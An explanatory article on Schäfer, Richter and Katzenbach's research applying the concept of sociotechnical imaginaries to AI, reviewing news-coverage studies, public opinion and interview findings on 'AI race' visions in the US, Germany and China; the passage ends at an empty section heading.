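# Mike S. Schäfer and co-authors on sociotechnical imaginaries and the politics of AI

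## What is a sociotechnical imaginary, and why did Schäfer's team apply the concept to AI?

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, publicly performed and institutionally backed vision of a desirable social order that a group hopes to achieve through science and technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 article on why the United States and South Korea governed nuclear power so differently. It comes from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how societies and technologies shape each other. Communication researchers Vanessa Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Mike S. Schäfer argued for applying the concept to artificial intelligence in their 2023 handbook chapter *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted in Richter's 2026 dissertation). They argued that the futures governments, companies, journalists and citizens imagine for AI influence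 how people develop, fund and govern it.

### The researchers and their project

Schäfer is professor of science communication at the University of Zurich. According to the *Mike S. Schäfer* page of IKMZ, the university's communication department, he studies how people communicate science, technology and expertise, with climate change and AI among his main cases. Katzenbach, at the University of Bremen, studies how AI becomes an institution, and led a parallel comparison of Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Germany. In her dissertation, *Negotiating the future of AI*, Richter (2026) drew on 40 expert interviews to trace how organised participants in the debate over AI push the futures they prefer. She pays particular attention to platform companies such as Meta and Alphabet, which develop AI and also host much of the public debate about it.

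All three worked on a research project that shares the chapter's title and compares China, Germany and the US. It began in 2021 with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation (DFG). IKMZ's project page, *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, lists total funding of 633,637 Swiss francs. The DFG's record, *Die "Imaginaries" Künstlicher Intelligenz*, lists Katzenbach as applicant and Schäfer as cooperation partner. The other members were Jing Zeng, Saba Rebecca Brause, Yishu Mao, Daria Dergacheva and Daniela Mahl.

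The project abstract, on the Swiss AI Research Overview Platform's page *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, lists four research questions: how to define imaginaries and find them in data; how politicians, scientists, companies and NGOs try to get their views into public debate, and which of them succeed; which imaginaries dominate that debate; and how all of this varied between the three countries from 2012 to 2021. HIIG, the Berlin internet research institute where Katzenbach then worked, set a more ambitious aim in *The construction of artificial intelligence* (2020). It promised to examine how far the communication strategies of dominant actors explain the different paths that AI took in each country. Mapping who said what is not enough on its own to answer that causal question.

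The publication list on the *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence* page of ZeMKI, Katzenbach's research centre in Bremen, lists Schäfer as a co-author of the 2023 chapter, a 2023 survey of research on media coverage, a 2025 analytical framework and a 2026 comparison of news coverage. He did not co-write the study of company strategies by Mao, Richter and Katzenbach, the study of competing imaginaries by Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, or the Twitter analysis by Richter, Dergacheva, Kuznetsova and Katzenbach.

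### From imagined communities to nuclear power

The noun "imaginary" came to STS from social theory. Benedict Anderson argued in 1983 that a nation is an imagined community because its members picture themselves as one people, even though most of them will never meet. Two decades later, Charles Taylor wrote about social imaginaries, the shared understandings by which people judge what is normal in their dealings with one another. He stressed that people challenge and remake these understandings. Richter and colleagues say both men inspired Jasanoff and Kim.

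According to a 2017 review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* by the British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS), Jasanoff complained that theorists in this tradition, who studied how nations hold together in the imagination, had hardly looked at science, technology or infrastructure. STS scholars, in turn, knew far more about laboratories and designers than about governments. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a grant proposal for work from 2007 to 2009, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling adapted George Marcus's phrase "technoscientific imaginaries" to include society.

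Jasanoff and colleagues opened the proposal with the case of Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean scientist who had fabricated his results on cloned human embryos. After he was exposed, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance, provided it had the "indigenous technology" for the cloning. Observers abroad dismissed this as nationalism. Jasanoff and colleagues saw a shared vision in which Korean technology secures the nation's future. They added that Germans and Americans also fought over stem cells based on what kind of country they wanted.

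In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) illustrated the concept with nuclear power, comparing the United States and South Korea, whose leaders had long linked the technology to the nation. According to the Harvard STS Program, where Jasanoff is based, President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech presented peaceful uses of nuclear energy alongside the bomb. The American state then presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and therefore needed "containment". In South Korea, the dominant vision was "atoms for development", in which nuclear power would help build up the country. The country's 1972 constitution included an article on encouraging science and technology for the sake of the national economy.

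Both visions influenced laws and physical projects. The US Department of Energy planned permanent markers at a waste site in New Mexico to deter people from digging there by accident in the future. According to Jasanoff and Kim's notes to *Containing the Atom*, South Korea capped liability for a nuclear accident at 3 billion won (about 6.2 million US dollars) in 1975 and at 50 billion won from 2001, while the American total was 10 billion dollars. A poorer country would probably have set a lower cap anyway, so the gap alone is weak evidence. The two countries also responded very differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

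South Korea had bought reactors from the American firm Westinghouse, so the hardware can hardly explain all of this. It is harder to say whether the imaginaries do. In *Methodological Pointers*, its advice to researchers, the Harvard STS Program recommends comparison because it exposes what people inside one country take for granted, but concedes that such comparison does not necessarily seek causal connections that hold across cases. The German and Swiss team adopted the comparative design, so their study has the same limit.

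### The 2009 and 2015 definitions

In 2009 Jasanoff and Kim defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in how a country designs and carries out "nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects". They gave the state a central role, linking imaginaries to "active exercises of state power" such as choosing development priorities, allocating funds and building infrastructure. In their account, imaginaries both describe the futures a state could attain and prescribe those it should.

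Jasanoff rewrote the definition in 2015, in the opening chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a book she edited with Kim. She defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She added that they are "animated by shared understandings of forms of social life and social order", and that this order must be "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology".

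A sociotechnical imaginary must be "collectively held." According to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision does not qualify until others share it and people start working to make it real. By that standard, a chief executive's essay about AI curing every disease presents a vision that could become an imaginary, but the essay alone does not make it one.

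"Institutionally stabilized" means the vision has entered laws, budgets, organisations or routines, as South Korea's vision entered its constitution. "Publicly performed" means people act it out before an audience, as Eisenhower did at the United Nations or as a company can do with an advertising campaign.

The word "desirable" fits AI awkwardly. According to *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, a master's thesis chapter on the Futures Garden site, Jasanoff accepts that fears accompany new technologies but holds that the effort to develop them starts from "positive visions of social progress". Much of the public talk about AI concerns futures that nobody wants, so Richter defines AI imaginaries as dominant visions of "(un)desirable futures", and the project team revised the concept in its 2025 framework.

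The phrase about social life and social order means that an imaginary is a vision of a society rather than of a device. A country in which machines do the routine work and everyone shares the proceeds could be one, but a faster chip could not. "Attainable through, and supportive of" means that technology is supposed to bring about the good society, which is in turn supposed to favour more technology. The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes a political version of this loop, in which imagined futures help to justify spending on science, and scientific advances then make the state look like a responsible steward. STS scholars call the mutual shaping of knowledge and social order co-production.

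The main change to the concept since 2009 is that imaginaries are no longer attributed only to nations. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, identify its extension to corporations, social movements and professional societies as one of two theoretical advances. The Harvard guidance adds foundations, and gives IBM, Apple and Greenpeace as examples. Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR*, warns that talk of a national political culture can hide dissent within the country, which is another reason to loosen the concept's tie to the nation. For AI the extension is indispensable, because companies build so much of the technology and promote their own visions of the future.

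On a strict reading of the 2015 definition, however, a vision that stakeholders are still fighting over is not an imaginary, because it is not yet collective or stable. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that imaginaries of AI may meet the definition only after people have negotiated them in institutions or in public. They want researchers to study those negotiations, which means studying visions before they fully meet the definition.

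### What separates an imaginary from a frame

Communication researchers already had a well-tested tool for studying public debate, the frame. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects over others. For example, a newspaper can treat facial recognition as a matter of security or privacy. Schäfer's team would have had little reason to borrow the term "imaginary" from another field if it meant only a frame about the future.

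Richter and colleagues say that imaginaries differ from frames and narratives in two respects. First, an imaginary refers to a potential development of technology and society, which usually lies in the future but may already be under way somewhere else. For example, a German politician who holds up a Chinese city as a model or a warning would be describing a possible Germany. Second, an imaginary goes together with action by the state or other powerful stakeholders, who put resources into realising or preventing that possibility. Frames and narratives mainly concern communication. "Policy frames", a term from policy research, come closer to imaginaries because they join a way of presenting a problem to a course of action, but they are usually more concrete and tied to a particular policy.

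Scholars in the Harvard programme draw similar boundaries. They describe imaginaries as less explicit and less goal-directed than problem frames or policy agendas, and as more futuristic than master narratives, which rest on historical memory. They also separate imaginaries from the "media packages" that William Gamson and Andre Modigliani found in news about nuclear power, arguing that imaginaries involve state power and the management of dissent as well as discourse.

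An earlier study of national AI strategies by Jascha Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) illustrates the use of distinguishing narratives from imaginaries. The narratives about AI were very similar in the United States, China, France and Germany, but the imaginaries differed sharply. A researcher who compared only the narratives would have concluded that the four governments wanted much the same thing.

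The link to resources matters most here, and it is also harder to study. Richter and colleagues say an empirical study should record who proposes an imaginary, which aspect of AI it concerns, why its proponents call it desirable, how far it reaches in time and space, how certain it supposedly is and whom it would affect. A coder can find all of this in a newspaper article. Researchers who recorded only these things would have a detailed account of how people talk about AI's future, but they would need other evidence to show that anyone had spent money or passed a law because of that talk.

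### Why AI?

Richter and colleagues applied the concept to AI because of a combination of three circumstances. People use the word "AI" for many different things, often inconsistently. Governments and companies have committed very large sums to technologies called AI. And Richter and colleagues judged that the technology could still develop in different directions.

They call this openness interpretative flexibility, a term Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker introduced in 1984. People can understand and develop a young technology in different ways, and they argue over these until one version prevails and the alternatives are forgotten. Every technology "might have been otherwise", so this alone doesn't set AI apart. The chapter claims more specifically that AI had not yet settled and "seems to be in a formative phase". The team infers this from the combination of vague talk and intense political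 and economic activity. The inference is reasonable but dated, since the project's abstract places the formative years roughly between 2012 and 2021.

If Schäfer's team is right that "AI" is a vague term, then when a parliament funds AI, whoever supplies the idea of what it is gains influence over where the money goes. Stakeholders therefore have a motive to promote ideas of AI that suit them. An analysis of frames would capture those ideas but could miss the funding, so the team wanted a concept that covers both.

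They also suggest that "AI" can itself be considered an imaginary. The term originally named a research field that took shape around the 1950s, which Marvin Minsky described as making machines do what would take intelligence in a human. It has since covered very different techniques. In expert systems, people write down the criteria, such as residence, income and spending habits for a credit score. In machine learning, the system derives its own decision rules from data that somebody has already classified. Enthusiasm for each rose and fell, and the slumps are known as AI winters. The label also went in and out of fashion. Richter and colleagues cite a study of the German press by Fischer and Puschmann, in which "AI" returned from about 2015 as the word for things that had often been called "algorithms" or "machine learning".

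The suggestion is attractive, but the chapter's argument for it is hasty. It rests on the ambiguity of the term "AI", and a word such as "software" can be ambiguous without carrying any vision of society. Better support comes from a fact reported elsewhere in the chapter, that most governments have issued national strategies under the name "AI", with both a picture of the future and measures for reaching it. That begins to look like the institutional backing that Jasanoff's definition requires. Katzenbach's related work at HIIG more carefully describes AI as both a cluster of technologies and a sociotechnical imaginary, which societies are institutionalising at the same time.

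Some of the people who spread the term "AI" see the problem. One journalist told Richter that the wider public had co-opted the term to mean "a thing", and that journalists follow what people understand.

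## According to the 2023 chapter, who builds visions of AI's future, and whose prevail?

Richter and colleagues describe companies, governments and civil society groups competing for public attention. Each wants people to take it seriously as a voice on AI and to share its judgement of the technology. News media carry these views to a wide audience, and public opinion in turn puts pressure on companies and governments. Richter and colleagues conclude that industry has come to dominate the debate. They base this on other people's research, nearly all of it from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their findings describe the debate before then.

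### Companies, governments and civil society

Technology companies have been remarkably successful, in this account, at presenting AI as inevitable and as necessary for solving major social problems. The two claims support each other. If AI is coming anyway, a parliament can only decide how quickly to adapt, and if AI will also improve schools or hospitals, delay looks irresponsible. Richter and colleagues mention two popular versions of this vision, a coming revolution in educational technology and a "fourth industrial revolution" that will change all of society.

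Companies spread these visions through their websites, press material and social media, and they also lobby. The chapter's examples of lobbying concern the Bipartisan Innovation Act in the United States, a bill that could have brought large research investments into AI, and the European Union's rules for the digital economy. Richter and colleagues say the companies' aim is deregulation and commercial advantage. The American bill is a poor example of deregulation, since it is about public money for research. Both examples are evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but not that they succeeded.

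The chapter also cites Bareis and Katzenbach's warning that hopes of a "comforting technological fix" for structural problems weaken political debate. But companies cannot assume that the public will accept their visions of the future. After public controversies over AI, some began to involve outsiders in designing their systems, which researchers have called a "participatory turn".

Governments promote their own visions, especially in their national AI strategies. In a study of Western European policy, Ossewaarde and Gülenç found that officials presented AI "as a salvific force that works for the good of the nation". China's government presented it as a way to gain more influence in the world. Richter and colleagues see a general push for international competitiveness, along with reliance on each country's older institutions and calls to give citizens more power.

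Governments also write rules. In 2018 the German parliament set up a commission of inquiry into how AI and automated decisions would affect society, and in 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on AI. A single document can cover both funding and regulation. In its 2018 strategy, the German government called for investment in business and research but also insisted that AI should serve the needs of the general public, as Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) note in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*.

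Civil society groups focus on equality, ethics, who will be harmed by AI, and the distance between those who make decisions about it and those who live with the results, especially minorities. The chapter cites a 2018 report in which the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, argued that the people most at risk are "often those least able to contest the outcomes". Some activist groups have published their own ethical principles for AI, and disability advocates have worked on AI applications. Governments have also consulted citizens as part of their AI policies. The researcher Paltieli interprets these consultations as a kind of collective imagining, in which citizens and the state work out what to expect of each other.

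Richter and colleagues admit that research on the futures these groups want is clearly lacking, so it is hard to tell whether such visions lost to those of industry or whether scholars seldom looked for them. Another weakness of the threefold division is that it gives scientists no group of their own, although they are among the most quoted people in AI news.

### What studies of the news found

The chapter describes European and American coverage of AI as often sensationalised, led by industry and politicised. The evidence for sensationalism is the weakest of the three and comes from Goode's *Life, but not as we know it* (2018), an essay on science fiction, media events and predictions of machine superintelligence. Goode calls much popular coverage sensationalist and potentially misleading, but did not count articles. The essay mainly defends "evocative stories" as a way for ordinary people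 to enter a debate about a difficult technical subject.

Researchers who counted articles and images found tamer coverage, at least in Germany. Kieslich and colleagues sorted 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics, and economic topics, such as trade fairs, company news and smart products, took up the most space. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images published in six German print outlets in 2019 and 2022/23 and found that people, rather than robots, dominated them.

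The claim that industry leads the coverage has much better support. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles dealt with industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to brain preservation. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from academia and six times as many as from government. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best way to solve the problem it was meant to address.

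In this research, "politicised" means that outlets emphasised different topics depending on their political leaning. Brennen and Nielsen found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. This difference does not mean that the two groups had rival plans for AI.

In Germany, Fischer and Puschmann's *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* (2021), which covered January 2005 to June 2020, also found that economic topics and speakers dominated and that the tone was mostly positive. According to *Medialer Diskurs über Algorithmen mit blinden Flecken beim Gemeinwohl* (2021), a press release from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the foundation behind the study, Fischer and Puschmann used software to find the themes in about 18,000 texts, then had a random sample of 300 articles and 1,000 tweets coded for speakers, tone, opportunities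 and risks. Business topics made up 42.5 percent of the material, social and political topics 31.5 percent and technology 26 percent.

The chapter reports that the private sector is similarly dominant in China, but one study it cites gives a more mixed picture. Zeng, Chang and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, compared the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, with public posts on the social media platform WeChat, using 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018. They expected WeChat users to challenge the official view, but both sources were strongly positive, focused on economic potential and rarely critical. They also found that both industry and political actors, including government agencies, dominated the discussion. Where the state and companies promote much the same future, calling it "industry-led" leaves out the state's role.

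In a companion to the chapter, also from 2023, Schäfer and Katzenbach joined Saba Rebecca Brause and Jing Zeng to review 30 published studies of media coverage of AI. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports their main result as a strong rise in the volume of coverage, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The review gives the chapter's account a broader base, but the two probably share several studies, so they do not count as independent confirmation. In *Robots and Code*, Krause quotes Brause and her co-authors calling media coverage an important indicator of the central issues, actors and frames in the debate, which is a weaker claim than saying that coverage causes what happens to AI.

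Two recent studies complicate this account for the period just before ChatGPT. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) identified who offered each interpretation of AI in eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. They found at least one interpretation in 1,588 articles. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent, although the researchers had expected business to lead.

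Setting the journalists aside removes much of the conflict with the British result. Business then accounts for about 36 percent of the remaining interpretations, close to the one-third share that Brennen and Nielsen found among sources, though the match is only rough because the units differ. Scientists account for about 31 percent, much closer to business than in Britain. The older work missed how much of the interpreting reporters do themselves. Reporters often favoured AI too, and a relatively high share of their statements about progress were positive.

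In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 percent of the articles, while costs were more prominent in 37 percent. Grandiose promises were rare. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common, and over half of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. Only five raised the fear of massive job losses.

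Tone varied greatly with the choice of sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles that cited no such people. The intended tone may have influenced the choice of sources, since a reporter who sets out to write a friendly product story will naturally call the manufacturer first. Even among articles that quoted only interested parties, 21 percent stressed costs, usually because the journalist added criticism.

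Neither study covers the surge in reporting after ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues cite conflicting results on that coverage. Some researchers found more emphasis on risk than before, while another found that positive coverage still prevailed. Most looked only at headlines or parts of articles because there was so much to read.

### What publics thought

In a 2018 British survey cited in the chapter, respondents had a broad idea of AI but no detailed understanding. Younger people were more optimistic, but worry about jobs was common across the population. A 2021 survey of eight countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Korea, found widespread concern about jobs and privacy. In the United States, fear of harm outweighed optimism. Richter and colleagues caution that most such research came from Western and often English-speaking countries.

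They suggest that popular culture may explain part of this, since many people's ideas about AI come more from films than from facts. They cite Cave and colleagues, who linked more positive views in East Asia to friendlier robots in its popular culture, and Western unease to more frightening ones. The link is plausible, but regions also differ in their economies, governments and experience with automation, so it is hard to isolate the effect of popular culture by comparing them.

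In China, too, public views can differ widely from the dominant message. The chapter cites a study by Mao and Shi-Kupfer of WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where users voiced a wide range of concerns but generally did not discuss fairness and bias. Public anger over particular applications led to changes in law and company practice. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the general public on Zhihu had less trust in corporate self-regulation than the cultural elites who wrote on WeChat.

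More recent evidence from China is mixed. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. According to the article, optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a country that lived through mass layoffs in the 1990s. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) examined 20,037 posts about AI ethics on the platform Weibo from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users responded with emotion and particularly with satire, which a yes-or-no survey would miss.

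In *Envisioning AI futures*, the most direct recent study of what people can imagine, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, excluding those studying science and technology. They asked each student to picture a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, regardless of likelihood, and asked separately what the student expected.

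Students easily imagined bad futures. They described uprisings and machine dictatorships, often by naming *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and one student who had never seen *Terminator* claimed to be influenced by it. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, or consisted of improved versions of today's conveniences, such as robots that wash the dishes or a house that obeys spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this asymmetry the "AI futures imagination gap".

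They attribute the gap to a lack of stories. Most students thought the films exaggerated and that anything like them was one or two centuries away, so belief in disaster does not explain why it was easy to describe. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or similar tools and drew on that experience for some of what they had previously taken from films. Many still found it hard to picture a future in any detail.

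The sample is small and consists of young, educated people in one city, and disaster may be easier to narrate than contentment, whatever films a person has seen. The result still matters for the chapter's argument because Jasanoff's definition requires a shared vision of a *desirable* society, and these students had hardly any. The good futures they described look a lot like advertisements for household gadgets. If the students had absorbed industry's vision, they had absorbed it as a promise of convenience, with little about how people would live together.

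### Does industry's vision prevail?

The studies make a good case that companies supplied more of the topics and quotations in AI news than any other outside group, at least in Britain and Germany before ChatGPT. The conclusion that companies' *imaginaries* dominate is a stronger claim. Richter and colleagues concede that little research had applied the concept to AI, and that the existing studies of European and American news had not focused on it. They therefore took visions, hopes and fears from studies designed for other purposes and interpreted them as parts of imaginaries. But industry-led coverage doesn't always contain an imaginary. For example, a British article about a running shoe with AI in it counts as industry-led but contains no real vision of society.

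A vision of AI's future can also be prominent without the public agreeing with it. Americans worried about AI even though the English-language press mostly stressed its benefits. In China, coverage and public opinion are both favourable, but the government backs the same message, so the companies alone can't be credited.

Success in policy also needs separate evidence. The chapter gives examples of lobbying, but it also describes European plans to restrict some uses of AI, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies control the debate. Zai and colleagues noticed that politicians and business people spoke about AI in similarly positive terms, and thought this might indicate a link between them. It might, but politicians could also speak positively about AI because they have their own reasons to want economic growth.

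Richter and colleagues identify several gaps in the research. Scholars had applied the concept of imaginaries to only a few countries, such as the United States and China. They had mostly studied single fields, such as politics or the economy, and select groups, such as politicians or business representatives. They had no agreed way to measure an imaginary, and often did not distinguish it clearly from a frame, a narrative or a discourse. They also needed to explain more clearly the role of parliaments, news, social media and popular culture as places where imaginaries appear.

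The last gap weakens the claim about industry the most. Researchers had paid too little attention to competing imaginaries of the same technology in the same place and time. To show that one vision prevailed, they would have to follow it and its rivals through the same debate and see which of them people adopted.

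## How did the team study these visions in the United States, Germany and China, and what did it find?

In *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication* (2025), Saba Rebecca Brause, Schäfer, Katzenbach and three colleagues defined the visions they study. Richter, one of the six, quotes the definition in her dissertation: "publicly constructed visions of (un)desirable socio-technical futures", which "can guide action, mobilise resources" and set out how people might bring those futures about or prevent them.

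This definition drops Jasanoff's requirement of collective and institutional backing, so it covers the unsettled visions that the 2023 chapter aimed to study. Katzenbach and Richter used a 2023 version, in which such visions "guide action", for a conference panel that Stanusch, Rogers and colleagues (2024) published as *AI Industry Expectations and Underperforming Imaginaries*. The 2025 wording adds "can", so researchers have to find out in each case whether a vision shifted any funding or changed any law.

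The framework includes undesirable futures because, as Richter explains, a vision can rally people against something as well as for it. A parliament that bans facial recognition in public places, for example, is acting on a picture of a society it wants to avoid. Jasanoff had already partly allowed for this. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an article on the stories people tell about AI, quotes her and Kim as saying that imaginaries "encompass both positive and negative imaginings", and elsewhere she mentions "resistance against the undesirable". But such resistance still aims at a better society, while the 2025 definition counts a feared future as an imaginary even if no one offers a better one.

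The researchers asked four questions about each text, most of them familiar from the 2023 chapter: what role AI plays in the imagined future; whether that future is desirable, for whom and why; which technology "AI" refers to; and who is speaking. Suppose a hospital director tells a newspaper that image-recognition software will find tumours sooner. The role is helping doctors with diagnosis, the future is desirable for patients because treatment starts earlier, the technology is image recognition, and the speaker comes from a hospital. The first three questions come from Jasanoff's work. The fourth comes from communication research, which treats the news as a place where groups compete to be seen and to have their interpretations heard.

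### AI in the health news

Brause, Heng Yang, Schäfer and Zeng tried these questions out on news about AI in healthcare, in a paper for the same 2024 panel. They took articles published between 2012 and 2021 in five leading newspapers from each country. They then ran a separate topic model for each country, using software to group words that tend to appear in the same articles. Each model produced one healthcare topic, which the researchers examined for recurring themes, guided by the four questions.

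The team found five imaginaries. In all three countries, newspapers described a future in which AI improves healthcare. American and German papers focused on better care for individual patients, while Chinese papers described a health system that could treat more people, and to the same standard across the country. The same scan-reading program could fit either vision, as a second opinion for one patient or as a substitute for specialists a rural hospital cannot recruit.

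The other two imaginaries concerned epidemics. American and Chinese papers both described how AI could help hospitals cope with extra demand and help control the spread of infection. The American version focused on patients and hospitals, while the Chinese version focused on crowds seen from above. The researchers found no German counterpart.

Speakers from the technology sector helped build all five imaginaries. Civil society speakers appeared only in the American and German coverage, and government speakers appeared only in the Chinese coverage. The technology sector's role in all five fits the 2023 chapter's claim about industry's prominence only loosely, because the paper reports which groups appeared but not how often.

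Brause and her co-authors attribute the differences to national circumstances. China's media are largely under state control, so they give space to officials' views. The state also largely controls China's health system, and the country's demographics create pressure to expand care, which would explain the Chinese interest in capacity. The more privatised American system would explain the interest there in individual patients. They suggest that Germany's traditional caution about new technology could explain why it has only one imaginary.

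The point about the Chinese media is the most convincing, because the researchers had reason to expect it before they looked. It does not explain why government speakers were missing from the coverage in both Western countries, whose governments also had plans for AI. The German case weakens the argument from health systems. Most Germans have statutory health insurance, yet German papers focused on individual patients just as American ones did, so a privatised system cannot be necessary for that focus.

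The explanation for Germany's single imaginary is even weaker. A cautious public should produce more visions of harm, and it isn't clear why it would produce fewer visions overall. The method may explain the result, because the researchers examined one topic per country and German articles about AI and Covid-19 could have ended up in a different topic.

The similarities may be more important than the differences. Jasanoff and Kim had stressed how far two countries diverged, but this team concludes that the imaginaries were "well-established" and "cross-national", with differences at a lower level. Agreement is probably easy in healthcare, since hardly anyone objects to better treatment. As the paper describes them, none of the five imaginaries is a future to be prevented, so the team had little chance to test the newest part of its definition with this material.

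### Forty interviews and three versions of the "AI race"

Newspapers contain what people were willing to say in public, which Richter found could differ greatly from what they said elsewhere. She interviewed two employees of the same technology company within about a week. One, who wrote the company's speeches, described a "vision of AI everywhere" in polished sentences. The other, who would meet only in person and out of town, began by describing AI as a great economic and social project, but later said that the industry's labels, such as "tech for good" and "trustworthy", had become "a running joke" among critics inside and outside it. In another paper from the panel, Nancy Baym, Chuncheng Liu and Ryland Shaw interviewed 36 Microsoft employees about the company's AI assistant, Copilot, and also found that staff partly echoed and partly contradicted the industry's message.

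Richter's two conversations are among 40 interviews from 2022 and 2023. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng analysed them in *Negotiating AI(s) futures* (2025), which Schäfer did not co-write. Richter first surveyed AI experts to find out whom to approach, but the survey worked well only in Germany. In the United States, email systems flagged her messages, and in China, university addresses were not public. The team then recruited through direct messages, personal networks and recommendations from earlier interviewees.

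In Germany and the United States, the interviewees came from industry, government, academia, media and civil society. The researchers recorded who promoted each vision, what kind of AI it involved and how desirable it was supposed to be. They also recorded where and when the imagined future was set and its likely consequences, which the healthcare study had not covered. They then examined how the visions related to one another within and across countries. They identified three dominant imaginaries in each country.

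| Country | Imaginary | Who promoted or described it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | AI race for sovereignty | Government, industry associations, NGOs |
| Germany | AI as a tool in human control | Academics, later also NGOs and industry |
| Germany | Cooperation for innovation | Industry, groups tied to it, unions |
| United States | AI race for global dominance | Government and industry |
| United States | AI as a key technology for the future | Large technology companies |
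| United States | AI as a tool | Academics, NGOs, journalists, researchers inside technology companies |
| China | AI as a trustworthy solution to social problems | Interviewees from several sectors |
| China | A stumbling AI superpower | Experts in industry and universities |
| China | A tech culture of quick returns that does long-term harm | Experts in industry and universities |

The "AI race" was the only imaginary that all three countries shared, but they imagined winning it differently. For its German supporters, winning meant sovereignty, with Germany and Europe keeping an important place in the world economy on their own terms. They saw regulation as a way to compete, because other countries might copy good European rules for AI, as some had copied Europe's privacy law. But one interviewee pointed out that large companies support regulation partly because they can afford to comply.

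In the United States, government and industry talked about dominance and saw regulation as a handicap. Several interviewees repeated the slogan that Europe regulates and America innovates. Some interviewees considered the race with China a symptom of how poorly officials and the public understood AI. In the vision of dominance, winning would also address the public's fear of losing jobs, though it is hard to see why beating China would protect American office workers from automation.

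Chinese interviewees were proud of their country but also quite pessimistic. They worried about its dependence on foreign chips, and one compared making advanced chips to building airliners, which China had also found difficult. Another thought that state support favoured large companies over the small teams that make real breakthroughs, and gave OpenAI as an example of such a team. Chinese experts often idealised European privacy law. Experts in each country seemed to fear that others had a better approach.

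Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng conclude that industry benefits from the race, because companies can ask for money and favourable rules in the name of national competitiveness. They also found that companies in Germany and China had adopted government-led visions, which qualifies the 2023 chapter's account of industry setting the terms for everyone else.

In this study, the label "imaginary" covers a wide range of things, including some that fit Jasanoff's concept poorly. The idea of a race ranks countries but leaves open how people would live in the country that wins. One American interviewee complained that there was no real long-term vision, and that the most distant goals anyone had were net-zero climate targets. The Chinese complaint about quick returns is also a poor fit, since it is mainly about what is wrong with the industry now.

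### The vision of AI as a tool

In both Germany and the United States, the researchers found a counter-imaginary, a vision that challenges the dominant one. Its supporters described AI as a tool under human control and rejected claims that it would solve everything or take over. An American interviewee compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing until someone picks it up. On this view, people who deploy a system are responsible for what it does, and critics should name the specific technology they mean instead of arguing about "AI" in general.

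German industry also supported this vision by the time of the interviews, which makes it less of a challenge than it first appears. The vision can reduce hype and still help sales, because a company that sells AI has good reason to tell the public that its product is a tool and will not replace anyone. It also leaves open whether the developer, the buyer or the employee who uses the system should answer for harm.

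The researchers could not interview Chinese journalists or NGOs. Journalists talked to them informally but declined interviews because the state owns most media organisations. Few civil society groups in China work on AI. The study's conclusion that Chinese visions largely agreed with party policy may therefore partly reflect who could safely talk to foreign researchers. The experts who did take part were still quite critical, and some said companies treated their ethics teams as obstacles.

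### Twitter, WeChat and the companies that run platforms

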